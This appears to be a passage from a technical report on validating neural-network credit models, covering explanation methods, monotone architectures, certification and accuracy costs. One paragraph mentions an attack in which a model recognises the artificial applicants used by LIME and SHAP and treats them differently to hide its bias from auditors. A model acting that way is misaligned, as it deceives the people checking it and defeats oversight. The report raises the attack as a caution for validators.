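The two Shapley values add up to 3.5, the whole difference between −5 and −1.5, and this property is a large part of their appeal. But the late payment gets a positive value even though it lowers this borrower's estimated risk. This happens because the Shapley value averages the late payment's effect on the real borrower, −0.5, with its effect on an imaginary borrower with an empty card, +1. If the borrower pays late a second time, the log-odds fall to −2, but the Shapley value of late payments doubles to +0.5.

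The result also depends on the baseline. Compared with somebody who has a full card and no late payments, the late payment has a Shapley value of −0.5, which is correct. A validator can confirm a problem with full cards by choosing that baseline, but will probably miss the problem unless they already suspect it.

The same thing can happen in a trained network. In *Can I Trust the Explanations?*, Chen (2023) trained a network with ten hidden units on the Give Me Some Credit data and reached an AUC of about 0.80. One borrower had three payments at least 90 days late, one 60–89 days late and one 30–59 days late. When Chen added another payment 30–59 days late, the estimated probability of default fell by 1.5 percentage points, but the Shapley value for the number of such payments rose.

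Shapley values can still prove that a network violates a monotonicity requirement. If a model is monotonically increasing in a feature, the feature's Shapley value cannot fall when the feature rises and everything else, including the baseline, stays the same. A fall therefore proves a violation, but a rise does not prove that the model is monotonic, as Chen's borrower shows.

Exact calculation is slow because 20 features can form more than a million sets, so software often uses random samples, which add some error. Even so, SHAP, the best-known software for the purpose, is among the most widely used explanation methods at British financial firms, according to a 2024 survey that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite.

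### Integrated gradients

The method of integrated gradients moves all the features from the baseline to the borrower's values together, in a straight line, and adds up the slopes on the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

x is the borrower, x′ is the baseline, and t runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the borrower. In the example, the third unit switches on two thirds of the way along this line. The slope for late payments is 1 before that point and −0.5 after it, so the late payment gets ⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × (−0.5) = +0.5. The full card gets +3, and the total is again 3.5. The sign for the late payment is wrong again, because most of the line passes through borrowers with emptier cards.

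Integrated gradients work better for comparing long delays with short ones. Chen proves that if a longer delay always raises a model's estimated risk at least as much as a shorter one, integrated gradients give each longer delay at least as much weight on average. Shapley values do not have this property. Suppose a model estimates risk as log(1 + 10a + 9b), where a is the number of long delays and b the number of short ones. One more long delay always raises the estimate more than one more short delay. The table shows the results for a borrower with four long delays and one short delay, compared with a borrower who has none.

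| | Per long delay | Per short delay |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.67 | 1.25 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.80 | 0.72 |

A validator who relied on the Shapley values might wrongly conclude that this sound model treats shorter delays as worse than longer ones, and reject it. In Chen's trained network, integrated gradients gave payments at least 90 days late less weight per payment than those 60–89 days late, which proves that the network violates the rule. The Shapley values showed a similar pattern but could not have proved the violation.

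The method requires a differentiable model, so it works for neural networks but not for tree-based models. It also evaluates the network at impossible inputs, such as 0.4 late payments.

### Reading the weights of a ReLU network

For networks built from ReLUs, a validator can avoid approximation altogether. Such a network is a separate weighted sum in each region of the inputs, and Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020), in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, calculate the weights directly. With two hidden layers, the feature weights in a region are

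w = W₂ D₂ W₁ D₁ W₀

The W's are the network's weight matrices. Each D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every active unit in a layer and a 0 for every inactive one, so the product keeps only the routes through active units. For the borrower with one late payment and a full card, the reversal is visible in the weights, which are −0.5 for late payments and 1 for card use.

| Method | Effect given to the late payment |
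|---|---|
| Average change, with 90% of applicants using 20% of their limit and 10% using all of it | +0.85 |
| Shapley value, compared with an empty card | +0.25 |
| Integrated gradients, compared with an empty card | +0.50 |
| Weight in the borrower's own region | −0.50 |
| Actual effect for this borrower | −0.50 |

The weight is still only a slope, so it can differ in sign from the effect of a whole late payment when the input is close to the edge of a region, as in the previous section.

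The bigger difficulty is the number of regions. Sudjianto and colleagues trained a network with four layers of 40 units on about 7,900 of FICO's home equity applications. The applicants fell into 7,423 regions, nearly one each, and 98.2 percent of the regions contained a single applicant or only applicants with the same outcome. The description is exact but too long for anyone to read, and a region with one applicant provides almost no evidence that its weights are right.

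To shorten the description, they merged neighbouring regions with similar weights and fitted a new logistic regression to each merged group. On the FICO data, this usually left only one or two groups. Over 100 repetitions, the merged model had an average AUC of 0.805, compared with 0.800 for the network. They concluded that a logistic regression was enough, which in this case was a good reason not to use the network.

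Their other credit example is more encouraging for networks. They trained a network with only two layers of five units on home loans and found 62 regions. Higher credit scores lowered the estimated risk and higher loan-to-value ratios raised it, as a lender would expect. Sudjianto and colleagues, two of whom worked at Wells Fargo, argue that a validator can therefore judge the network's conceptual soundness as well as that of a traditional regression. That seems fair for a network this small. But after merging the regions into three groups, they found that a longer prediction horizon lowered the estimated risk of weak borrowers and raised that of strong ones. They considered both effects consistent with business intuition. They may be right, but a lender would have a more convincing case if it had written down the expected signs beforehand.

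They examined only regions that contained somebody from the training data. A bank can also calculate the weights for each new applicant, which takes a computer almost no time. If an applicant falls in a region where late payments have a negative weight, the bank could send the application to a human reviewer. This would catch some of the network's mistakes before the bank made the loans, though it would not repair the network.

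### Do the tools find the features that matter?

The largest public test of explanation tools on credit models is *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner and Spiess, 2023), a study with the research organisation FinRegLab. The researchers used US credit bureau records of about 650,000 people who had applied for a credit card. They trained a logistic regression and a small network with 44 features each, and boosted trees and a larger network with 652 features each, on half of these records. Seven technology companies took part, and the researchers added open-source tools of their own.

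In one task, the tools had to name the four features that did most to cause each of 3,000 refusals. Blattner and Spiess had no list of correct answers, so they tested the tools indirectly. They looked for other applicants who closely resembled the refused one on those four features and checked whether the model would approve them. If it would, something other than the four features must have mattered. They also changed the four features, in a favourable direction where possible, and measured how far the estimated risk fell. For comparison, they did the same with four features chosen at random.

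The table gives average results for the complex models. LIME fits a simple linear model to a network's predictions for artificial applicants similar to the real one.

| How the four features were chosen | Similar applicants the model would approve | Change in estimated risk | Refused applicants approved after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest positive Shapley values | 4% | −4 points | 13% |
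| LIME | 28% | +1 point | 3% |
| At random | 33% | 0 points | 2% |

Shapley values did clearly better than chance, while LIME did hardly better. The gap was smaller for the logistic regression, where the approval rate among similar applicants was 9 percent for Shapley values and 18 percent for LIME. This makes sense because LIME assumes that the model is roughly linear near the applicant.

In a separate set of tests for model risk management, some tools could account for much of a model's overall behaviour and much of the change in its predictions when the researchers applied it to data from a different period. Others again did no better than random features. A bank therefore cannot assume that a tool works because it is popular or sold by a vendor.

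The tests showed whether a tool had found features that mattered to the model, not whether they mattered in a sensible way, so these results do not establish that a network is sound. The credit bureau had concealed the names of some features, so the participants could not fully use lending experience to judge the effects. Blattner and Spiess also warn that a short list of important features may leave out how a model behaves in atypical situations, where a reversed sign is most likely to go unnoticed.

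### Explanations of retrained models

The previous section showed that retraining a network may change its explanations for individual borrowers. Rankings of features across all borrowers can also be less stable than they appear. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) retrained several models and compared their five most important features according to SHAP. Two neural networks typically shared only two or three of the five, while two tree ensembles of the same kind usually shared four or five. The models predicted how companies ship goods, so the figures may differ for credit. Agreement across a full ranking can also be misleading. Rankings of all 47 features from different kinds of model agreed closely, mainly because most of the features were unimportant in every model.

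Something similar may explain part of the high overall agreement that Lin and Wang found between boosted-tree models of Taiwanese card customers. They ranked features by adding up each feature's absolute Shapley values across all customers. The feature that marks customers who were eight months behind in April ranked last in all 100 models. Only two of the 30,000 customers were that far behind. The feature would probably rank last even if a model treated those two people absurdly, so a validator can learn little from a stable ranking about how a model handles rare cases.

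Features that carry nearly the same information cause another kind of instability. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) compared how 50 boosted-tree models trained on breast cancer data ranked such features by importance. For four pairs with correlations of 0.96 to 0.99, the order flipped between 28 and 48 percent of the time, where 50 percent would be chance. Credit data contain many such pairs, such as the average card balance over six months and over twelve. A bank can group related features together, which Blattner and Spiess found made the results of good tools differ less.

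*CredWise* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.996 between feature importances in credit data from 2017 and from 2018. This stability is useful for monitoring, but it does not show that a network trained with a different seed would use the same features.

Unstable explanations can still be accurate, because explanations of two networks should differ if the networks rely on different features. A validator therefore has to repeat the analysis whenever the bank retrains the network, and cannot treat one network's explanation as a fact about borrowers.

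### Explain the network or replace it?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should use models that people can understand directly, not black boxes explained afterwards. An explanation that matched a network perfectly could replace the network. Any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases, and the person relying on it does not know which. Rudin also disputes that black boxes are generally more accurate on data with meaningful features, such as credit records. If an interpretable model predicts just as well, a lender that uses a black box risks a misleading explanation without gaining accuracy.

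Sudjianto and colleagues' results illustrate both halves of this argument. Their exact description of the FICO network contained thousands of formulas, and a logistic regression performed about as well as the network. The example in this section also supports Rudin's argument, since two respected methods gave the late payment the wrong sign.

Explanations can also be deliberately misleading. Sudjianto and colleagues mention an attack that can hide a model's bias from LIME and SHAP. Both methods run the model on artificial applicants, so a model that can distinguish these from real ones may treat them differently. A bank is unlikely to do this to itself, but it might want to run its own tests on real applicants before it trusts a vendor's explanations.

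The best reply to Rudin is that a validator does not need an explanation that could replace the model. An imperfect method is still useful if it finds faults, because a fault is easy to confirm once found. Chen discovered that one more late payment lowered a borrower's estimated risk. Whatever the weaknesses of Shapley values, anyone can confirm this by running the network with and without the extra late payment. Blattner and Spiess also show that some tools identify features that matter, even in models with hundreds of inputs.

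This reply holds for finding faults but not for showing that there are none. A bank that wants to use an ordinary network has to argue that it searched thoroughly enough for faults, whereas a bank with a short scorecard can show the examiner every effect. Chen, who does not object to networks as such, concludes that it is better to start with a monotonic model than to rely on explanations to debug a non-monotonic one. This is good advice for loan decisions, because a lender usually knows the right sign of at least some effects.

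### What the 2026 guidance changes

The FDIC and the other two supervisors now accept "interpretability measures" as a possible alternative to evaluating a model's theory. A bank can therefore present such evidence for a deep network more easily, but the evidence is no stronger than before. The guidance counts both a chart of average effects and a test of every past borrower as interpretability measures, although only the test could have exposed the fault in the example.

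The supervisors also expect critical analysis of the quality of a developer's evidence, and a bank can apply this to the explanation tools. It could build a copy of its network with a deliberate fault, such as lowering the estimated risk for borrowers who pay late and have reached their card limits, and ask the validators to find the fault using the proposed tools. If they cannot, finding no fault in the real network is very weak evidence that it is sound. A bank could also compare its tools' results with those from randomly chosen features, as Blattner and Spiess did.

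For a network that decides on loans, a reasonable file would show whether each important feature should raise or lower the estimated risk, how many past borrowers have estimates that move the wrong way when a feature is changed by a realistic amount, and who those borrowers are. Shapley values could help the validators decide where to look. An examiner should be wary of a file that contains only a ranking of important features, because late payments can rank first and still lower the estimated risk of the people most likely to default.

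## Can a network be built or proved to have the right feature effects?

A developer can build a deep network in which one more late payment never lowers the estimated risk, for any applicant and whatever the training data. The proof is a few lines long and holds for a network of any size. A developer can also train an ordinary network and then prove that its effects have the right direction, but this is practical only for small networks or under extra restrictions. Both kinds of proof cover only the direction of an effect, so a network can pass and still give late payments far too much weight, or almost none.

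### Networks without negative weights

The simplest construction forbids negative weights. Each unit calculates σ(w₁h₁ + … + wₙhₙ + b), where the h's are the values from the previous layer and σ is the activation, a nonlinear function. Suppose no w is negative and σ never falls as its input rises, which is true of the ReLU. Suppose also that one input to the network rises while the others stay fixed.

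1. Every weighted sum in the first layer stays the same or rises, because the input that rose has a non-negative weight. The outputs of these units therefore stay the same or rise too.
2. Every unit in the second layer receives values that have stayed the same or risen, so its output also stays the same or rises.
3. The same argument applies to each later layer, up to the last one, which gives the log-odds of default.

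The network is therefore monotone in every input. The small network from the last two sections,

log-odds of default = −5 + x + 4u − 1.5 max(0, x + 2u − 2)

breaks the rule because of the weight −1.5. That weight is the reason a first late payment (x) lowers the estimated risk of somebody with a full card (u = 1).

Some features, such as the average age of accounts, should lower the estimated risk, so the developer reverses the sign of those inputs. A feature whose effect may go in either direction can have weights of either sign in the first layer, as long as all the later weights are non-negative. *Monotonicity Under Federated Aggregation* (Alif and Afrin, 2026) builds its monotone network this way. To keep a weight non-negative, the computer stores a number v that can be positive or negative and uses |v| as the weight, so the usual training methods still work.

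The signs hold at every step of training and for every random seed, so a bank does not have to prove them again each time it retrains the network. This also helps in federated learning, where several institutions train a shared model without exchanging customer data, usually by averaging the weights of their separate networks. An average of non-negative weights is still non-negative, so the shared model keeps the same signs. If some weights are negative, averaging can destroy monotonicity. In an example from Alif and Afrin, neither max(0, 2x) nor −3 max(0, 2 − x) falls as x rises, but averaging their weights gives −max(0, 0.5x + 1), which falls for every x above −2.

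### Curves that bend the wrong way

Non-negative weights work badly with ReLUs because they limit the network to convex functions, whose curves never bend downwards. A ReLU is convex because it is flat and then rises. Adding convex functions with non-negative weights gives another convex function, and so does applying a ReLU to one. Each additional late payment must therefore add at least as much to the log-odds as the one before, however many layers the network has.

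Loan records often show diminishing effects instead. In one of Chen and Ye's models of the Give Me Some Credit data, a first payment at least 90 days late adds 1.7 to the log-odds of default, and a second adds only 0.5. The closest convex fit is a straight line, which understates the effect of the first delay and overstates the effect of later ones.

Oddly, the problem goes away if all the weights are negative. The function max(0, 2 − x) falls as x rises, and a negative weight turns it round again. The formula

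change in log-odds = 2.2 − 1.2 max(0, 1 − x) − 0.5 max(0, 2 − x)

gives 0, 1.7 and 2.2 for zero, one and two delays, and it never falls. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, proved that a ReLU network with four layers and no positive weights can match any finite set of points that is consistent with monotonicity, given enough units.

In practice they drop the restriction on signs altogether. A layer with inputs z calculates

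W⁺σ(z) + W⁻σ(−z) + b

where W⁺ holds the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones. Since σ(−z) falls as z rises, multiplying it by a negative weight gives something that rises. Every weight can therefore have either sign, and training decides which way each part of the curve bends.

Earlier designers used activations that level off at both ends, such as the logistic function. These also allow any monotone shape, but a unit learns very slowly once its input reaches a flat part, and the output has a fixed limit no matter how extreme the applicant is.

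### Min-max and lattice networks

A min-max network has the same flexibility without any activations. It calculates many weighted sums with non-negative weights, divides them into groups, takes the maximum in each group and then takes the minimum of those maxima. The sums can't fall when a feature rises, and so neither can their maxima or the final minimum, which makes the result monotone. Taking maxima bends a curve upwards, and taking minima bends it downwards. For example, the curve for 90-day delays is min(1.7x, 1.2 + 0.5x).

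These networks are hard to train because each borrower in the data affects only the one weighted sum that determines the output. Tan mentions a recent smooth version that fixes this. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) describes a variant in which each maximum passes through a small monotone network before the final minimum. The resulting network can still approximate any smooth monotone function.

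A lattice network stores values in a table and interpolates between them. With late payments x and card use u both scaled to run from 0 to 1, the table has four entries: a for a borrower with neither, b for a late payment only, c for a full card only, and d for both. In between, the output is

f = (1 − x)(1 − u)a + x(1 − u)b + (1 − x)u·c + x·u·d

The slope for late payments is (1 − u)(b − a) + u(d − c), which cannot be negative if b ≥ a and d ≥ c. The developer therefore only has to enforce inequalities between neighbouring entries. A monotone lattice could not reproduce the invented network from earlier sections, in which a late payment lowers the risk of someone with a nearly full card, because that would require d to be smaller than c.

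A single lattice with 20 features would need 2²⁰ entries, more than a million. Deep lattice networks instead combine many small lattices, each with a few features, and rescale the values with one-dimensional curves before and after them.

These designs seem to predict about equally well. Sartor and colleagues compared eight kinds of monotone network on loans from Lending Club, and each classified between 64.9 and 65.4 percent of borrowers correctly. A lender can reasonably choose the one its staff find easiest to train and explain.

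### One curve for each feature

A network that is monotone by construction can still be hard to understand, because the effect of a late payment may depend on every other feature. A neural additive model avoids this by giving each feature a small network of its own and adding up the results:

log-odds of default = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

It resembles a scorecard with smooth curves in place of bands. A validator can plot all p curves, which together describe the model completely. Each curve applies to every applicant, whereas a partial dependence plot shows an average. If the late-payment curve rises between one late payment and two, a second late payment raises every applicant's log-odds by the amount of that rise.

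Only differences along a plotted curve are meaningful, because the developer could add a constant to the curve and subtract it from β without changing the model's predictions. A curve can also have a strange shape in a range with hardly any borrowers, so it helps to show the number of borrowers underneath.

An additive model cannot represent a true interaction, such as a late payment that matters more when the card is full. GAMI-Net, a design by Yang, Zhang and Sudjianto, adds a function of two features for each of a small number of pairs, which a validator can plot as a heat map. The slope for late payments is then the slope of its own curve plus its slope in every pair that includes it. To check the sign, the validator takes each number of late payments, finds the smallest slope in each pair across all values of the partner feature, and adds these slopes to the slope of the curve. If the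 total is never negative, an additional late payment never lowers the estimated risk.

### Chen and Ye's monotone networks

Nothing in the additive form makes the curves rise. In their 2022 paper, Chen and Ye enforced this with a penalty during training. They placed evenly spaced points along the range of each feature and measured the slope of its curve at every point. For the features that should raise the risk, the penalty is the sum of the squared negative slopes:

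h₁ = Σ max(0, −f′(x))²

A similar penalty, h₂, grows wherever the curve for a shorter delay is steeper than the curve for a longer one. It enforces weak pairwise monotonicity, which compares borrowers with equal numbers of both delays. Training then minimises

prediction error + λh₁ + ηh₂

The multipliers λ and η start at zero, and the developer raises them and retrains until both penalties disappear.

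Checking a grid is not quite a proof, since the slope could be negative between two points. With one input per curve, this is easy to rule out. If the slope changes by at most M per unit of input and the points are a distance d apart, the slope between points is at most Md/2 below the slope at the nearest point. With M = 2 and d = 0.01, a slope of at least 0.01 at every grid point guarantees that the slope is never negative between them.

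Chen and Ye used the 30,000 Taiwanese card customers and about 121,000 borrowers from Give Me Some Credit, and kept a quarter of each dataset for testing. To avoid discrimination, they left age out of both datasets, and also left gender, education and marital status out of the Taiwanese one. In 2023 they used Give Me Some Credit again to test a model that also satisfies strong pairwise monotonicity. The table shows each model's AUC and which rules it satisfied.

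| Model | Taiwan, 2022 | Give Me Some Credit, 2022 | Give Me Some Credit, 2023 | Monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.736 | 0.779 | | Not examined |
| Ordinary network | 0.789 | 0.800 | 0.795 | Not examined |
| Additive network | 0.789 | 0.800 | 0.798 | Broke individual (Taiwan), weak and strong pairwise (Give Me Some Credit) |
| Monotone additive network | 0.792 | 0.800 | 0.800 | Kept individual and weak pairwise, broke strong pairwise |
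| Monotone network with grouped delays | | | 0.802 | Kept all three |

On the Taiwanese data, the ordinary additive network's curve for September payment status fell beyond two months of delay, and the curves for July and May fell more sharply. The penalty removed these reversals. On Give Me Some Credit, every curve rose, so checking the sign of each one would not have revealed the fault. Chen and Ye found it by comparing the curves with each other.

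Under the monotone additive network, a borrower can lower their estimated risk by paying even later, as in the made-up example from an earlier section. For a borrower with one payment at least 90 days late, one 60–89 days late and one 30–59 days late, the three curves add 1.7, 1.4 and 0.8 to the log-odds of default, or 3.9 in total. If the shortest delay runs past 60 days, the borrower has two delays of 60–89 days and none of 30–59 days, and the total falls to 1.7 + 1.7 + 0 = 3.4. Waiting another month therefore reduces the estimated odds of default by about 40 percent.

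Chen and Ye fixed this by putting the three delay counts into one joint function and leaving the other features as separate curves. In the new model, the same borrower goes from 3.1 to 3.2 after waiting. The drawback is that a three-dimensional table replaces three curves. The cumulative counts suggested earlier for scorecards would probably give the same guarantee and keep the curves separate.

These results provide little evidence about deep networks, because each network had only one hidden layer with two logistic units. The monotone additive network for Give Me Some Credit therefore has only about 55 parameters. Chen and Ye tried up to 20 units and two hidden layers and saw no obvious improvement. They also acknowledge that they do not yet have a certification method for all three kinds of monotonicity.

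### What a penalty cannot promise

The grid works because each curve has one input, or three at most. For an ordinary network with 20 features, a grid with ten points per feature would have 10²⁰ points, so the developer has to apply the penalty to a sample of points. The network then learns the right feature effects near those points but may not have them elsewhere.

How well a penalty for wrong signs works depends on the inputs it is applied to. In 1,320 training runs on six prediction tasks from fields such as credit, health and criminal justice, Alif and Afrin found that networks without constraints violated at least one expected sign on 7 to 87 percent of possible inputs, depending on the task. They compared a penalty applied only to real records with one that also used random points from the whole range of inputs. The two worked about equally well for people like those in the data. Over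 the whole range, adding random points left fewer violations in all 30 comparisons, with no loss of AUC. Adding them takes little extra effort and should help most when a lender moves into a new market.

It still does not remove every violation. If none turn up at 2,000 random points spread evenly over the range of inputs, one can be 95 percent confident that the signs are wrong on less than 0.15 percent of that range. But a small part of the range can contain a much larger share of applicants. For example, the region where three particular features are all in the top tenth of their ranges makes up only 0.1 percent of the total. If the three are card use, recent credit applications and late payments, many of the people a lender refuses may be in that region. A validator should therefore test real applicants as well as random points.

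Alif and Afrin also warn against testing a model by picking random pairs of borrowers and counting how often the one with more late payments gets the lower estimated risk, because the two borrowers differ in other ways too. On the scorecard from the first section, someone with one late payment who uses almost none of their card limit has a 9.0 percent risk, while someone with no late payments who uses nearly all of it has a 12.3 percent risk. The scorecard is monotone but would still fail this test. Penalizing a network for such pairs can push it to ignore useful features.

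### Searching for the smallest slope

*Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2020) searches the whole input range for the smallest slope instead of sampling points. If that slope is zero or more, the network is monotone.

The search is possible because a ReLU is either on or off, and the slope depends only on which units are on. In the small network above, let z be 1 if the third unit is on and 0 if it is off. The slope for late payments is 1 − 1.5z. If the lender accepts up to ten late payments, the sum x + 2u − 2 lies between −2 and 10, and two inequalities connect z to the borrower:

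x + 2u − 2 ≤ 10z

x + 2u − 2 ≥ −2(1 − z)

The sum must be zero or less when z = 0 and zero or more when z = 1. Minimising 1 − 1.5z under these conditions is a mixed-integer linear programme, a standard type of problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The minimum is −0.5, and the solver also returns a borrower who produces it, such as somebody with a full card and one late payment.

If the weight −1.5 is changed to −0.8, the slope is 1 when the unit is off and 0.2 when it is on, so the network passes. A rule against negative weights would have rejected it. The main advantage of proof after training is that the developer can use more of the networks that are in fact monotone. In one network that Liu and colleagues certified, about 43,000 of the 100,000 routes from constrained inputs to the output had a negative weight.

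With n hidden units, there are up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off units. The solver avoids listing them all by letting some z's take values between 0 and 1, which gives a lower limit for the slope across many combinations at once. It can stop as soon as that limit reaches zero, even before it finds the exact minimum. For a network with one hidden layer of 100 units, Liu and colleagues needed less than four seconds on a computer with 48 cores.

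Deeper networks are much harder to verify. Their slopes contain products of z's from different layers, and the direct method needs an extra variable for every route through the network. A network with three hidden layers of 20 units has 8,000 routes, and Liu and colleagues expected that solvers would not be able to verify one of that size within an hour.

They get around this by cutting the network into two-layer blocks and certifying each block separately. If no block's output can fall when its inputs rise, the whole network's output cannot fall either. The developer adds a penalty for each block, multiplies it by ten whenever a block fails certification, and trains again. To leave the other features unconstrained, half of the units between blocks have no connection to the constrained features. On about 419,000 Lending Club loans, this method produced a certified network with three hidden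 layers and 8,502 parameters, compared with 29,949 in the deep lattice network they tested. The estimated risk never falls as past bankruptcies or the debt-to-income ratio rise, and never rises as credit score, income or length of employment increase.

Certifying block by block gives up part of the advantage, because some monotone networks contain blocks that are not monotone. Better solvers will help, but probably not without limit. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, classifies the monotonicity check for ReLU networks as co-NP-complete. One borrower for whom a feature has the wrong effect is enough to prove that a network is not monotone, but most computer scientists believe that no method can quickly confirm every monotone network. This result concerns the worst case, and a network trained to pass the check may be easier to certify than most.

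Another recent approach changes the network so that bounding its output needs no search. Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026), in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, write the output as g − h, where g and h are both networks whose outputs never fall when an input rises. Suppose a borrower's card use is between 40 and 60 percent. The output must then lie between g(40%) − h(60%) and g(60%) − h(40%), and computing these bounds takes only two runs of each network.

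This guarantees a limit on how much the estimate can move, which is directly relevant to the sensitivity analysis that US supervisors recommended in 2011. It does not prove the sign of any effect, since h can outweigh g. The limits can also be much wider than the true movement, so Fingerhut and colleagues train the network to keep them narrow. They tested the method on formulas and simulated physical systems, so lenders would still have to try it on credit data.

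### Repairing the violations

The violations a solver finds can be used as training data. In *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks*, Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues (2020) search around each training record for the input that most strongly contradicts the network's estimate. In credit, this might be an imaginary borrower who has fewer late payments than the real one and is otherwise identical, but shows the largest increase in estimated risk. They give each input they find the same outcome as the real record, add it to the training data and retrain the network, up to 40 times.

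On four datasets about cars, house prices, heart disease and incomes, this reduced the number of violations by 62 percent on average but usually did not eliminate them. Alif and Afrin use a faster version that searches randomly for violations and adds them to the penalty. It left less than 0.2 percent of the range in violation, but they could still certify only the networks that were monotone by construction.

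Sivaraman and colleagues guarantee monotonicity by adjusting the network's estimates at prediction time. To score an applicant, a solver searches all possible applicants who have the same unconstrained features and are no higher on any constrained feature, then returns the highest estimate in that group. This result, which they call the upper envelope, is monotone because raising a constrained feature only adds people to the group, so the highest estimate cannot fall.

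In the small network, the upper envelope gives every borrower with a full card an estimated risk of 26.9 percent, the figure for no late payments. This removes the reversal, but late payments no longer affect the estimate for these borrowers.

One can also build a lower envelope, which assigns each person the lowest estimate among people who are the same or higher on the constrained features. Sivaraman and colleagues use whichever envelope fits the training data better. The lower one can be dangerous in credit. The small network estimates a risk of 0.2 percent for somebody with a full card and ten late payments. That estimate is absurd, and such a borrower may not exist, but the lower envelope would assign it to everyone with a full card, and lenders would price their loans on it.

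The envelope added a few seconds per prediction for a network with three layers of 12 units. Finding the worst pair of inputs anywhere in the range took 48 minutes for the same task. A few seconds is acceptable for a single loan application, but a bank that rescored a million existing accounts at three seconds each would need about 35 days on one computer. The time also grows with the size of the network.

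For a new credit model, construction therefore looks like the better choice. It adds almost no computation when the network makes a prediction, it works at any depth, and a validator can check it by reading the code that sets the weights. Certification is more useful for a bank that already has a small network and wants to know whether it can keep using the network.

### Faults that the right signs do not prevent

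A network that gives every applicant the same probability of default satisfies every monotonicity constraint, so proving that the signs are right doesn't show that the model is useful. More realistic models can have effects of the wrong size, which are harder to notice. In Chen and Ye's monotone additive network, a first payment 30–59 days late adds 0.8 to the log-odds of default, which multiplies the odds by 2.2. In their network with grouped delays, it adds 1.7 and multiplies the odds by 5.5, the same as a first payment 60–89 days late. Each feature's effect has the right sign in both networks, and their AUCs differ by only 0.002. To find out which network's estimate is more accurate, a lender would have to compare the predictions with actual defaults among borrowers who had one payment 30–59 days late and no other late payments.

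A lender can also set limits in advance on the size of an effect. It can extend the search for the smallest slope to the largest one, and penalize effects that are too weak as well as those with the wrong sign. But the right limits are hard to choose. Lenders know from experience that late payments are a bad sign, but they seldom know whether the first one should double the odds of default or multiply them by five.

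Interactions raise a similar problem. In the certified version of the small network, with the weight −0.8, a late payment adds 1 to the log-odds for a borrower with an empty card but only 0.2 for one with a full card. Perhaps a late payment adds little information when a full card already shows that the borrower is in trouble, or perhaps the network has picked up a chance pattern in the records. The sign is right in either case, so checking it can't settle which explanation is correct. An additive model or GAMI-Net gives the developer a short list of interactions to justify, but an ordinary monotone network can contain as many interactions as an unconstrained one.

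A proof about the network also does not establish that the loan data it learned from are sound. As the bankruptcy example showed, the right sign does not recover an effect that selective lending has hidden. The Lending Club data carry a different risk, which is that the network may learn from information that does not exist when somebody applies. Liu and colleagues describe the 28 features as including the loan's current status and latest payment. The network's modest accuracy of about 65 percent suggests that it did not simply read the outcome from these features, but the certificate for its five signs would have been equally valid if it had.

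The other 23 features had no required sign, so their effects can go in any direction, and some of them may act as proxies for characteristics that a lender must not use. Sivaraman and colleagues also warn that developers may impose monotonicity where it does not belong, and a guarantee makes that error worse. In the column discussed earlier, for example, 0 months since the last late payment means that the borrower has never paid late. An ordinary network can learn from the data that these borrowers are safe, but a network with the wrong constraint cannot, however many of them repay.

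## What does a constrained deep network gain or lose in accuracy?

Requiring each feature's effect to have the right sign usually reduces a model's accuracy only slightly, often by less than 0.002 of AUC when the lender has plenty of loans. On the columns of an ordinary credit file, a deep network seldom predicts better than boosted trees under the same constraints, and most of the gains researchers have found are small or depend on special conditions.

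The effect of monotonicity on a network's accuracy is easy to confuse with the difference in accuracy between a monotone network and other monotone models. Suppose an unconstrained network has an AUC of 0.800, a monotone network 0.798 and monotone boosted trees 0.799. The monotone network's AUC is 0.002 lower than the unconstrained network's and 0.001 lower than the trees'. A developer who compares only the two networks learns how much accuracy is lost to monotonicity, but not whether the lender needs a network.

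### The price of the right signs

Koklev's study is the broadest measurement of the accuracy lost to sign constraints. It compares boosted trees with and without them, using the same data and the same search for settings. The table shows the average change across three boosting programs. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for default, 0 for repayment), so a rise means less accurate probabilities.

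| Dataset | Training records | Features with a sign | Fall in AUC | Rise in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Taiwanese card customers | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Polish companies | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% | 12.9% |
| German Credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% | 0.9% |

The percentages are relative, so a 0.2 percent fall from an AUC of 0.86 is a drop of less than 0.002. For the Polish companies, imposing the signs damaged the probabilities much more than the ranking, and a lender that checked only the AUC would have missed most of the harm. On German Credit, one program did slightly better with signs than without, but with only 300 test borrowers the difference could easily be due to chance.

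In Chen and Ye's results in the previous section, constraining the networks to be monotone did not reduce their accuracy, and the monotone networks clearly beat logistic regression. A careful scorecard would probably narrow that gap, because its bands can follow a curve that plain logistic regression cannot. Poretschkin's scorecards, built on what appears to be a fuller version of the Give Me Some Credit data, had a higher AUC than Chen and Ye's network. The borrowers and features differed, so this does not rank the models, but it suggests that data preparation can matter more than the choice between a scorecard and a network.

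### A network that reads monthly histories

All these models start from fixed columns, such as the number of late payments. A network might offer more if it could read a borrower's monthly history and learn how to summarise it. Two papers from October 2026 test this under strict monotonicity. Tan wrote both alone, in a personal capacity.

Let x₁, …, x_T be a borrower's exposure in each month, for example the share of the card limit in use. Tan's network reads the months in order and keeps two numbers:

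eₜ = α·eₜ₋₁ + g₁(xₜ)

mₜ = max(mₜ₋₁, g₂(xₜ))

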